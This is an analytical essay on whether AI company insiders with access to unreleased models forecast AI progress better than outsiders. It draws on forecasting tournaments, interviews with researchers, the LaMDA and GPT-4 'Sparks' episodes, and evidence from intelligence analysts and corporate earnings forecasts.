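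Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, compared the result to "a parallel execution layer around human researchers". That seems a fair description of the published evidence and is close to what most people would want from an intern. I would count the forecast as correct by OpenAI's definition and unresolved by a more demanding one.

A target also differs from an ordinary forecast because the forecaster can work to make it come true. A builder who promises to finish a house by September may know nothing about the housing market, but does know the crew, the budget and the plans. OpenAI had the same kind of knowledge about its own project. The result is a reason to take its next deadline, in March 2028, seriously, but a weaker reason to believe what the company says about events it does not control.

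### What outsiders missed

The best set of scored forecasts by outsiders comes from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 domain experts and superforecasters answered questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and other risks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 questions to resolve, out of the tournament's 172. Four of the 38 were about how well AI would do on tests, and both the experts and the superforecasters gave low probabilities to the actual results.

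| What AI achieved | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If each row counts as a yes-or-no question, these probabilities give the experts an average Brier score of 0.58 and the superforecasters 0.82. Someone who answered "50 per cent" every time would have scored 0.25. However, all four questions depended on how fast language models would improve, so they are not separate tests. A person who misjudged that speed would have got all four wrong.

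Across all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. The typical forecaster in either group did no better than a simple rule that assumed no change or one that extended the existing trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not beat the rule that extended the trend.

The climate questions suggest that experts did better on AI because specialists in both fields expected more from the technology than superforecasters did. Climate experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. Experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The true figure was 0.01 million. On both questions, the experts' greater optimism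 made their forecasts less accurate.

AI company leaders may have the same tendency. Their forecasts since 2025 have been better than most, but this could be because they have access to unreleased models or because they are optimists in a field where optimistic forecasts have been right. Finding out which would require comparing them with outsiders who share their expectations but lack that access.

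Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* comes close to showing how well outsiders have predicted AI progress. The AI Digest, which publishes explainers and demonstrations of AI, recruited 421 people, mostly through its X posts and monthly newsletter, to forecast where AI would be at the end of 2025. Nearly three-quarters had professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

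| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 is an expert's score) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
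| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.625% |

On the two hardest research-related tests, the median forecast was almost exactly right, so an insider could have done little better a year ahead. The forecasters mostly worked from published trends. They also had some help from OpenAI, which had announced scores for its o3 model in December 2024, months before the public could use it. The organisers added those scores to the survey. Once a company publishes such results, outsiders can forecast from them as well as staff can.

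The respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected them later. Both groups predicted revenue and public opinion much less accurately than they predicted results on tests of AI ability. Company executives might easily have predicted revenue better than either group, because they can see their own sales, but nobody scored them on it.

### The expert panel

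The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month. Because everyone answers the same questions, the panel would be well suited to comparing insiders with others. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that 57 of the 277 experts who responded in August and September 2025 were industry professionals. The institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) found no systematic differences between the forecasts of industry professionals and those of computer scientists, economists and policy professionals. The typical expert expected much less progress than the leaders of the top AI companies did.

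That result is some evidence against the claim that working in the industry changes what people expect. But we can't infer from it how access to unreleased models affects forecasts, because "industry professional" is a broad category and most people in the AI industry have never used an unreleased model from OpenAI or Anthropic.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the panel gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Aigazine's *LEAP experts forecast 18% of work hours AI-assisted by 2030* gives the panel's figure for 2030 as 20 per cent. OpenAI's unreleased model reached that milestone in September 2026, about a year after the panel answered.

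The panel's most recent published forecasts of when AI will match human workers date from April and May 2026. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked when most panellists would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. AGI here means a commercial system that outperforms nine in ten professionals at almost all non-physical work for at most five times the cost. The median expert thought that agreement was 80 per cent likely before 2100 and, if it happened, expected it in 2050. Superforecasters expected it in 2047. The published summary doesn't separate industry staff from other experts.

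The question behind these dates asks about panellists' future opinions, so the dates do not mean quite what they seem to. The institute had to correct an earlier result for a similar reason. According to a discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's widely quoted 23 per cent for rapid progress by 2030 was a forecast of how panellists would answer later, not a plain probability that the progress would happen.

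On a more concrete question, participants predicted the longest software task AI could complete 80 per cent of the time by the end of 2026, measured by how long it would take a human expert. The record when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. Experts predicted 3.4 hours and superforecasters 3.5. Before the survey closed, METR reported that Mythos Preview had reached 3.1 hours.

This is one of the few cases where access would clearly have helped. Anthropic's staff had been using that model since February, so an employee who had tried it on long tasks could have told the panel in April that its year-end figure was nearly out of date. The advantage would have lasted only a few weeks, until METR published.

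### Changing one's mind without access

Outsiders can also revise their views in response to public evidence. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), Patel wrote that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason for the change was AI's rapid progress in mathematics.

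Patel doesn't work at an AI company, and he cited results that anyone could look up. He spends a lot of time talking to insiders, so their opinions may have influenced him, but he didn't need to take their word for the proofs. His new forecast is close to those of the company leaders, but that agreement doesn't make the forecasts right.

Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the start-up Mechanize, has seen the same proofs and expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a discussion that Patel published on 27 November, Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. Epoch AI had earlier described Erdil's timelines as several decades long. Epoch also explains that someone can accept rapid progress on tests and still expect a long wait if they think the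 tests are a poor measure of how close AI is to doing a whole job. Evidence of AI doing whole research projects unaided might settle that disagreement, but private test scores would not.

### Does the case against superforecasters apply to insiders?

Some AI researchers think superforecasters' views on AI deserve almost no weight. Superforecasters earned their name mainly on short-term geopolitical questions, and skill at predicting elections may not carry over to machine learning. These researchers argue that people should defer to someone only for a good reason, such as a visible record in that exact field, or work in a field that weeds out people who are wrong, as mathematics does because other mathematicians check the proofs.

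The poor forecasts of 2022 support the argument when it comes to AI's abilities, though it may be weaker now. In the spring of 2026, superforecasters expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks with 80 per cent reliability by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert did. Defenders of superforecasters also point out that forecasting AI's effects involves regulation, business and public opinion as well as computing, and nobody has a proven record in all of these.

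By the same standard, insiders' technical expertise isn't enough to make them reliable forecasters. AI companies hire people who can train models, and a researcher who forecasts badly can still have an excellent career. Training a model gives quick feedback about whether an idea works, but very little about whether a forecast for 2030 is right. If expertise in politics doesn't transfer to AI, expertise in building AI may not transfer to forecasting employment or regulation. Some insiders do have a visible record of forecasting what AI will soon be able to do, and it is better than the superforecasters'. Neither group has a record of forecasting self-improvement.

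### The next model and the longer run

Access to unreleased models should help most in predicting the next model, and the few clear examples fit this. In September 2026 Altman promised much more capable models, and the promise came true within days. In March 2025 Amodei said that Anthropic's models might reach the company's third safety level that year, meaning they could help unskilled people make biological or chemical weapons. Two months later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under the safeguards for that level, though as a precaution, because it had not been able to rule out the danger. But Amodei also told his March audience that nobody truly knows what models can do "until they're deployed to a million people".

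Access to unreleased models is less helpful for predicting AI's effects on society, because those effects depend on millions of people outside the company. Amodei's January 2026 essay forecast that AI would disrupt half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. The deadline is January 2031, and "disrupt" could mean anything from new software to mass redundancy. It will be easier to check the forecast in Anthropic's submission to the White House that by 2027, training a single leading model would require computing clusters drawing about five gigawatts. Companies that order the chips and sign the power contracts should be good at such predictions.

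Few forecasts of self-improvement can be checked yet. The closest to a partial test is of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research, written by the AI Futures Project, a research group outside the companies. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that progress in 2025 ran at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. If that continued, the scenario's takeoff (the period of rapid acceleration) would come between late 2027 and mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. But the grades cover only the stage before AI was supposed to transform research, so they don't show whether the scenario is right about what follows.

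The 2022 tournament is another reason to be cautious about using early results to choose between long-range forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of catastrophic risks by 2100 and found correlations close to zero, meaning that the most accurate participants were about as alarmed as the least accurate.

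## Do company researchers expect self-improvement because of what they see?

Company leaders have forecast recent AI progress better than most people, but optimists without access to unreleased models might have done just as well. The same doubt applies to their researchers. Many expect AI to take over AI research, but their access gives outsiders a reason to agree only if something the researchers saw inside a company led them to expect it.

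### Twenty-five interviews

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) asked researchers about this directly in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. In August and September 2025 they interviewed 25 people anonymously, for 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four used to, nine were academics, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or for non-profits.

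The groups agreed on many points. Twenty of the 25 called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI becomes very good at programming, then takes on more and more of the research, and finally runs whole research projects.

Company researchers and academics disagreed about how hard the path to self-improvement would be. Most of the company researchers thought that steady improvement would be enough. The academics' views varied more, and several expected major obstacles that only new ideas could overcome. One doctoral student doubted that current language models could produce ideas that transform a field, partly because even experts can't recognise such ideas in advance. Academics were also more sceptical about explosive growth.

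Some people with company experience had doubts too. Field later counted 16 participants who had at some point expressed scepticism about the "recursive" part of self-improvement. Of the 25 participants, 14 had never worked at a leading company, so at least two of the sceptics had worked at one. One current company researcher expected gradual change, while one professor saw no obstacle to automating a doctoral student's work.

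The paper's abstract reports that 17 of the 25 participants expected companies to increasingly keep advanced research models for internal use, but the main text gives a different count. Of the 20 who answered clearly, ten expected companies to keep such models internal, four expected public release, and six expected a mixture or thought it would depend on the company or on government. Even if those six are counted as expecting secrecy, the total is 16, not 17. On either count, few participants expected outsiders to get the best research models.

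The study is too small and selective to show how common these opinions are. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and about 14 per cent agreed to take part. They found some participants through papers and workshops on self-improving AI. Academics who work on that subject probably take it more seriously than other academics do, so the real divide could be wider. But the researchers found ten others through recommendations and professional contacts, including some from a training programme for AI safety researchers, and they looked for people who disagreed. That could have made the divide look wider than it is.

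Chance could also produce a large difference between such small groups. Suppose six of the seven company researchers and four of the nine academics saw a clear path to automated research. (These numbers are invented.) If employer made no difference, the probability that at least six of those ten people would come from the company group is

[C(7,6) × C(9,4) + C(7,7) × C(9,3)] / C(16,10) = 966/8008 ≈ 12 per cent,

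where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n.

The team's classification of the answers is another weakness. Field alone developed the categories for the main themes, and nobody tested whether a second reader would apply them the same way. For the charts that compare the groups, Claude classified each participant's position from the transcripts. The example prompt in the paper included the type of organisation the participant worked for. This could have biased Claude towards classifying company researchers' ambiguous remarks as confident, which would exaggerate the divide. The team could check this by rerunning the classification without the employer in the prompt.

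### Belief, experience and hype

Participants gave three explanations for the divide: people who already believe in the technology join the companies, staff see rapid progress firsthand, and companies benefit from hype. Only the second explanation would make access a reason to defer to staff.

Selection could produce a large divide without anyone learning anything at work. Suppose 20 per cent of AI researchers expect self-improvement soon, and these believers are six times as likely as the others to join a leading company. The share of believers among the company's recruits would be

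(0.2 × 6) / (0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 1) = 60 per cent.

If the companies hired only a small part of the field, the share outside would stay close to 20 per cent. The recruits could still be right, and some may have joined because they understood the technology early. That would be a reason to trust their judgement, but not to think they had seen anything decisive.

Academics may be a selected group too, since someone who thinks AI has no future is unlikely to spend a career on it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys of AI researchers may include too many people who are optimistic about the field's potential.

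The participant who stressed first-hand experience had already left a leading company. This researcher said people there remember what AI was like two and four years ago, and all the arguments for why progress would stop, which "just turned out to be false". But outsiders can look up most of those arguments and see what later models did. Company staff saw the arguments fail a few months earlier and more vividly, which may explain their greater confidence without giving them much more evidence. A private experiment showing that AI-driven improvements compound would be stronger evidence, but none of the participants quoted in the paper describes one.

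Hype explains companies' public statements better than it explains these interviews, since anonymous researchers had little to gain by exaggerating. It could still influence their answers indirectly if they come to believe what they hear at work. Company researchers reported that their colleagues discussed self-improvement regularly and that leaders encouraged it.

Academics face the opposite pressure. One participant said that anyone who raises the subject at a university risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and a professor described scepticism as part of academic culture. Researchers in both groups may therefore hold the views their colleagues reward. The effect of access is hard to isolate, because new company employees get access to private evidence and new colleagues at the same time.

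### How to tell the explanations apart

The three explanations predict different results from four comparisons.

| Comparison | Believers join companies | Staff learn from private evidence | Companies exaggerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts before and after joining | High from the start | Change after joining | Public claims change more than private forecasts |
| Current and former staff | Similar views | Views diverge as former staff's information ages | Former staff sound more sceptical |
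| Staff on and off a secret project | Similar views | Different views | Similar private views |
| Outsiders given temporary access | Little change | Views change | Little change |

For the first comparison, a company could ask job applicants for written forecasts and repeat the questions a year later. It should also question applicants who turned down its offers, since they would have seen the same public progress. If only the recruits changed their forecasts, selection could not explain the change, though the influence of new colleagues still could. Field and colleagues interviewed each participant only once, so their study has no earlier and later forecasts to compare.

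The evidence from former staff is mixed. The four in the study disagreed about how clear the path to automated research was. Andrej Karpathy, who helped lead OpenAI in its early years, told Patel in October 2025 that his timeline was about a decade. Fortune (2025) reported that he called this "five to ten times pessimistic" compared with many public predictions. Coxon, by contrast, left Anthropic warning that superintelligence was close. People who leave are not typical of those who stay, and their private information soon goes out of date.

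The study can't compare staff with and without access to a particular project, because it describes all the company participants as research scientists and does not record which unreleased models or results each had seen. Companies already restrict access to sensitive projects, so they could make the comparison themselves with an anonymous survey. They would need to survey staff before and after assigning them to projects, in case enthusiasts volunteer for the most ambitious work.

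Outsiders with temporary access offer a cleaner test of whether seeing unreleased models changes forecasts of self-improvement, because they can return to their old colleagues and jobs. METR's researchers have already had such access at Anthropic. Visitors like them would also have to record their forecasts before and after their access.

The best-documented cases of people changing their minds after using an unreleased model come from 2022 and 2023. They concern consciousness and general intelligence rather than self-improvement, but they show that people with access can interpret what they see in very different ways.

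### Blake Lemoine and LaMDA

In the autumn of 2021, the public could not use LaMDA, Google's system for building chatbots. Blake Lemoine, a Google software engineer, had signed up to test whether it produced discriminatory or hateful language. Tiku (2022) reports in *The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life* that Lemoine noticed LaMDA talking about its rights and personhood, questioned it further, and became convinced that it was sentient. He presented his evidence to Google. Blaise Aguera y Arcas, a vice president, and Jen Gennai, the head of responsible innovation, looked into his claims and dismissed them. Lemoine went public in June 2022, and Google fired him the following month.

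Many of the people who disagreed with Lemoine also had access to LaMDA. Google said that hundreds of its researchers and engineers had talked with the chatbot and that nobody else had claimed it seemed alive, according to Michigan Public's *The Google engineer who sees company's AI as 'sentient'* (2022). Google was defending itself, and any employees who partly agreed with Lemoine had good reason to keep quiet. But Aguera y Arcas rejected Lemoine's conclusion even though he was openly impressed by LaMDA himself. In an article for the Economist that June, he wrote that he had "felt the ground shift under my feet" while talking to it, and argued that neural networks were moving toward consciousness.

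Lemoine also had less access than his job might suggest. He said he had never been able to see LaMDA's inner workings, so he was judging it by its conversation. He told Tiku that he had concluded as a priest that it was a person, and had then tried to prove it by experiment. When Tiku asked LaMDA if it thought of itself as a person, it said no. Lemoine said this was because Tiku had not treated it like one, so it had given the answer it thought Tiku wanted. But if LaMDA adapted its answers to the questioner, its claims to be a person were also poor evidence.

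The main objection to Lemoine's claim is that a language model can produce such statements whether or not it is conscious. *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?* (Chalmers, 2023) describes a test in which Reed Berkowitz added the word "not" to one of Lemoine's questions and put it to OpenAI's GPT-3. In some runs GPT-3 agreed that it was not sentient, and in another it insisted that it was. Chalmers adds that LaMDA's ability to imitate such claims is weak evidence because it had learned from a huge body of human writing about consciousness. In the terms used earlier, the likelihood ratio of LaMDA's claim was close to 1. Chalmers did think that the models' general abilities gave some limited reason to take the possibility of consciousness seriously.

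Later access did not settle the question. Google first let members of the public try LaMDA in August 2022. According to Gizmodo, it offered them structured scenarios rather than open-ended conversation, so they could not repeat what Lemoine had done. In February 2023, Google announced Bard, a public chatbot powered by LaMDA. *Deanthropomorphising NLP* (2022) observes that greater public awareness of such models after ChatGPT's release did not lead to widespread belief that they were conscious.

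*No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models* (2026) reports more recent tests of openly available models, which also fail to support claims like Lemoine's. But one model's written reasoning for a denial mentioned the "typical stance" on the question. A model can learn to deny being conscious just as it can learn to claim it, so outsiders still have to interpret the answers, however many models they can question.

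### "Sparks" in GPT-4

The Microsoft researchers who tested GPT-4 before its release in March 2023 were closer to outsiders with temporary access. They worked for OpenAI's partner and main investor but had not built the model. After several months with an early version, they published a paper, *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, arguing that GPT-4 was a step toward a machine that could do anything the human brain can.

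Sébastien Bubeck, the lead author, said in Microsoft Research's *AI Frontiers* (2023) that he at first suspected GPT-4 was repeating patterns it had found on the internet. Then he asked it to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language mathematicians use for diagrams. He was fairly sure nobody had put such a drawing online, and the result convinced him that GPT-4 understood what a unicorn was. After the team deleted the code for the horn, GPT-4 restored it on request.

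Peter Lee, who led research at Microsoft, also said he had started out very sceptical, according to *Microsoft says new AI shows signs of human reasoning*, a New York Times article reprinted in Khaleej Times. These accounts are some evidence that access can change minds. But both men were recalling their earlier views, and colleagues who had tried GPT-4 and been unimpressed would have had less reason to tell a reporter.

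The day after the paper appeared, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that nobody could properly test its central claim without GPT-4's training data. If the model had already seen similar problems, a good answer might show memory rather than reasoning. Outsiders also couldn't repeat the experiments on the same model, because the Microsoft team had used a version without the later training that discourages hateful and other unwanted output. Microsoft said the public version was less powerful.

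The Microsoft team didn't know exactly what was in the training data either. Bubeck gave this as a reason for not relying on standard benchmarks, since GPT-4 might have seen the questions. Early access let the researchers try a better model than anyone outside could use, but it didn't give them the information they most needed to interpret its answers. So they invented unusual tasks instead, such as drawing a unicorn. This approach was sensible, though the paper acknowledged that it was subjective and informal.

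Once the public could use GPT-4, researchers found that its abilities were real but less dependable than the most impressive examples suggested. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked it to decode a simple cipher that shifts every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. It succeeded 51 per cent of the time when the answer was a likely sequence of words but only 13 per cent when the answer was unlikely, although the decoding rule was the same. In one example, GPT-4 correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit, but got the wrong answer when asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, a calculation with no special use.

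The Microsoft paper had also credited GPT-4 with a "very advanced level of theory of mind", the ability to work out what other people know and believe. Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023), in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, pointed out that this claim rested on a few anecdotes. They tested 15 language models, including GPT-4, on six kinds of social reasoning task and found some ability, but not a robust one. In a typical story, a person sees a container with a misleading label, and the model has to say what the person thinks is inside. The models did worse when the story was altered, for example by making the container transparent so that the person could see the contents.

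These tests don't refute the Microsoft paper, because they used later versions of GPT-4 and because a model can show "sparks" of general intelligence and still fail at many tasks. Bubeck himself said that GPT-4 could solve olympiad-level problems yet make elementary mistakes in addition. But he also called it "absolutely superhuman at coding", which is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, two years later, that experienced developers worked more slowly with newer AI tools.

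Bubeck was more perceptive about what might come next. He said a model that proved theorems beyond human mathematicians would leave "no ambiguity" about its intelligence. GPT-4 couldn't, but he thought it plausible that a later system would. OpenAI's Millennium Prize proof has since met that standard. Mathematicians could check the proof without seeing the model or its training data. With the unicorn, nobody could tell from the drawing alone whether GPT-4 had learned it from someone else's.

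## How do forecasters with secret information fare in other fields?

Researchers have compared the forecasts of people with and without private information in two fields outside AI. Some intelligence analysts can read intercepted messages, and company managers see their own accounts before anyone else does. Both groups also make many forecasts that soon prove right or wrong, which forecasters of self-improvement cannot yet do.

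### Where the 30 per cent claim comes from

According to a popular story, talented amateurs predicted world events 30 per cent better than American analysts with access to secrets. The amateurs belonged to the Good Judgment Project, a research team led by Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock. It competed in a forecasting tournament that IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, funded from 2010 to 2015. Each year the project named the most accurate 2 per cent of its forecasters "superforecasters".

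The earliest known source is David Ignatius's column "More Chatter Than Needed" (*The Washington Post*, 1 November 2013). Ignatius cited an unnamed participant in the project, who said that the top forecasters had done about 30 per cent better than the average for analysts "who could read intercepts and other secret data". The column doesn't give the number of questions compared or the scoring method. By April 2014, *The Washington Times* was repeating the figure, crediting it to NPR.

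Later writers often cited a 2015 paper by Seth Goldstein, who ran the programme at IARPA, and colleagues. Ignatius cannot have got the figure from it, because fewer than a fifth of its questions had closed when the column appeared, according to Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who work for Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project. The paper also never compared superforecasters alone with intelligence analysts, though a 2017 article by Mellers, Tetlock and others said it did. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler admit that their company's website added to the confusion.

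Ignatius may have heard about results from the previous year that nobody has published. Tetlock later gave a similar figure, "25 or 30 percent", quoted in AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. The claim could be true, but it is poorly documented, and the best-known argument against trusting people with secret information depends on an insider's account of unpublished data.

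### A classified market against an open one

Goldstein's paper compares forecasters who had access to classified information with forecasters who didn't. In 2010 the intelligence community opened a prediction market on its classified network for people with security clearances. Traders in a prediction market buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, so a contract that pays $1 and sells for 60 cents implies a 60 per cent chance. This market used points instead of money. The Good Judgment Project's forecasters, who used only public information, answered the same 139 questions as the market's traders between August 2013 and May 2014.

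The project's most accurate method had an error of 0.15, compared with 0.23 for the classified market, measured by a version of the Brier score averaged over the days each question was open. Good Judgment still cites a more precise figure from this comparison, 34.7 per cent. The method took the latest forecasts from selected participants, including ordinary forecasters and superforecasters. It gave more weight to people with good records, relevant expertise and favourable results on psychological tests, then pushed the combined forecast away from 50 per cent.

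That last step makes sense because each forecaster may hold a different piece of evidence. If several people with different reasons all say 70 per cent, their combined evidence may justify more than 70. One common formula is

adjusted forecast = p^a / (p^a + (1 − p)^a),

where p is the combined forecast and a sets the strength of the push. With p = 0.7 and a = 2, the result is 0.49/0.58, or about 84 per cent. This calculation needs no secrets, and the intelligence community could have applied it to its own analysts' forecasts.

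So the 34.7 per cent gap reflects a difference in method as well as in people. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a 2022 review by technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, notes that in the same study the project's forecasters did about as well as the cleared analysts when both groups used prediction markets. A simple average of the project's forecasts was notably worse than the classified market.

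The comparison between the two markets is the fairest available test of whether access to secret information helps, and it showed no clear benefit. But the groups differed in other ways. The project's forecasters received $150 gift cards for a year's work, and the classified market may have had too few active traders to set accurate prices. Analysts could also trade on subjects they knew little about, so a specialist in the Horn of Africa might have been predicting the value of the rouble. Intercepted messages would have been irrelevant to some questions. Secret information may therefore have helped on the questions it concerned without noticeably improving the average.

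### Analysts with the same secrets

Forecasters with access to the same secrets can differ in accuracy. *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018) compared a classified prediction market with 41 intelligence reports, each written by experts from several agencies. The market's traders and the reports' writers were all intelligence insiders.

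The reports rarely gave numerical probabilities, so the researchers turned their predictions into 99 questions and asked five experienced analysts to read the reports and judge what probability they implied for each question. They also posted the questions on the market. They measured how far each forecast was from the outcome, counting an event that happened as 1 and one that didn't as 0. The average error was 0.416 for the reports and 0.302 for the market.

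The traders had more recent information, since the questions reached the market between 13 and 237 days after the reports came out. But the market's advantage shrank from 0.170 for the shortest delays to 0.017 for the longest. It should have grown with the delay if fresh news explained the gap. When the readers took recent events into account, the reports' error fell only to 0.394.

Mandel (2019) argues in *Too soon to tell* that the study has a more serious weakness, which is that the reports' apparent accuracy depended heavily on who read them. Readers who made good forecasts of their own also tended to extract good forecasts from the reports, with a correlation of 0.98 across the five readers. On 22 of the 83 questions that at least two readers answered, their interpretations of the reports differed by 50 percentage points or more.

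Neither group did well compared with a forecaster who gave every event the same probability. The paper's data imply that only about 18 of the 99 events happened. Someone who answered "18 per cent" to every question would have had an average error of about 0.30, the same as the market's. Nobody could have known that share in advance, but a forecaster who guessed that most of the events would not happen could have come close. When the reports implied that an event was about 70 per cent likely, it happened only a third of the time.

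One possible reason is that intelligence reports are partly meant as warnings, and an analyst may get into more trouble for missing a war than for predicting one that never comes. The same could apply to AI researchers who warn about self-improvement. A warning can be worth acting on even if the event is unlikely, so outsiders should not read it as a prediction that the event is likely.

Stastny and Lehner also found that readers can learn from experts' evidence without accepting their forecasts. In 37 cases, readers changed their own probability in the opposite direction from what the report implied, and 32 of those changes made their forecasts more accurate. The sample is small, but the readers seem to have found facts in the reports that the experts had misjudged.

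| Forecasts compared | Who had classified access | More accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Good Judgment Project's best method and the classified market | The market's traders | The project, with 34.7% less error |
| The project's own market and the classified market | The classified market's traders | About equal |
| A simple average of the project's forecasters and the classified market | The market's traders | The classified market |
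| Analysts' reports and the classified market | Both groups | The market, with an average error of 0.302 against 0.416 |

### Who checks the analysts?

The intelligence community made little use of its prediction market. According to *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022), about 4,300 people submitted some 190,000 forecasts, but one official estimated that only 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports cited the market. Its funding ran out in 2020. The researchers interviewed 25 national security professionals about why agencies had neglected such tools. Sixty per cent gave answers related to bureaucratic politics, such as analysts' lack of career incentives to use them. Fifty-six per cent mentioned a lack of interest in numerical probabilities, and 48 per cent said people did not know how accurate the tools were.

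The US intelligence community also does not systematically measure its own accuracy, Friedman and Zeckhauser report in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable*. Lehner, Michelson and Adelman found in *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products* that many people in the community resist such measurement and would rather have colleagues review the analysis. Expert review can catch bad reasoning, but it can't show how often events that analysts call "likely" happen, so an organisation can collect secrets for decades without learning how well it interprets them.

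Canadian evidence is more encouraging. Mandel and Alan Barnes spent years checking forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, and Mandel expressed "cautious optimism" about their quality in Policy Options. Stastny and Lehner compare several studies on an index of calibration, which measures how closely forecasters' probabilities match the share of events that happen, with 0 as a perfect score. The Canadian forecasts scored 0.016, the classified American market 0.047 and the American reports 0.097, though the American questions may have been harder. The Canadian result shows that people with classified access can forecast well, but not that they did so because of the access.

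### Ellsberg's warning to Kissinger

Secrecy might also make people worse at using what they know. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, describes this danger in his memoir *Secrets* (2002). Late in 1968, Henry Kissinger was about to become President Nixon's national security adviser and receive clearances above top secret. Ellsberg had held such clearances and told him what to expect.

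Ellsberg said Kissinger would first feel exhilarated by the new information, then foolish for having written about these subjects for years without it. Within weeks he would get used to having it and start to think of everyone without it as a fool. He would need longer, perhaps two or three years, to discover how limited and misleading secret information could be. By then he would find it very hard to learn from people who lacked clearance. He would wonder what they would say if they knew the secrets, and stop listening to what they did know. Ellsberg also warned that Kissinger would have to deceive them about the secrets, which would make an honest exchange even harder.

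Ellsberg's account draws on his own experience and on watching colleagues, but nobody tested those officials before and after they received their clearances. He also published it more than 30 years after the conversation, when he had already become a prominent critic of official secrecy.

A commenter on the review by technicalities and colleagues cites experimental research by Travers and others, who found that people give secret information more weight than public information and consider it better. This supports part of Ellsberg's account, but it doesn't show whether clearance stops people learning from outsiders.

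If Ellsberg's warning applies to AI companies, an employee could gain evidence but lose judgement, which would strengthen one of Hall's two reasons for trusting an expert and weaken the other. An engineer who has seen an impressive private result might dismiss an economist's argument about electricity supply because the economist has not seen that result. But AI researchers have more contact with outsiders than officials with security clearances usually do. They read public papers, and many of their secrets become public within months, which gives them more chances to discover that an outsider was right.

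### When managers know better

Managers and financial analysts regularly forecast a company's earnings per share, and the company later publishes the actual figure in its accounts. Managers can see orders, costs and plans that analysts can't, but Hutton, Lee and Shu (2012), in *Do Managers Always Know Better?*, found that this gives them an advantage for only some companies.

Managers' forecasts were more accurate when earnings depended on decisions that outsiders would struggle to anticipate, such as when a company had unusually large stocks of unsold goods or was making a loss. Analysts were more accurate when a company's fortunes moved with broad economic factors such as growth and energy costs. An airline's managers may know they are about to close several routes, but that doesn't help them predict next year's fuel prices. The study found no sign that analysts knew more than managers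 about conditions in a particular industry.

However, managers may be better than analysts at working out how a public event such as a recession will affect their own company. *Economic Downturns and the Informativeness of Management Earnings Forecasts* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021) reports that managers' forecasts became more accurate relative to analysts' during downturns. This is compatible with the earlier study, since a manager may be no better than anyone else at predicting a recession but still know which customers will stop paying once it starts.

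Several studies found that managers' earnings forecasts were at least as accurate as the ones analysts made later, as Trueman notes in *A Theoretical Investigation into the Relative Accuracy of Management and Analyst Earnings Forecasts*. The analysts could combine the managers' published forecasts with what they already knew, but on average they would have done no worse by copying them.

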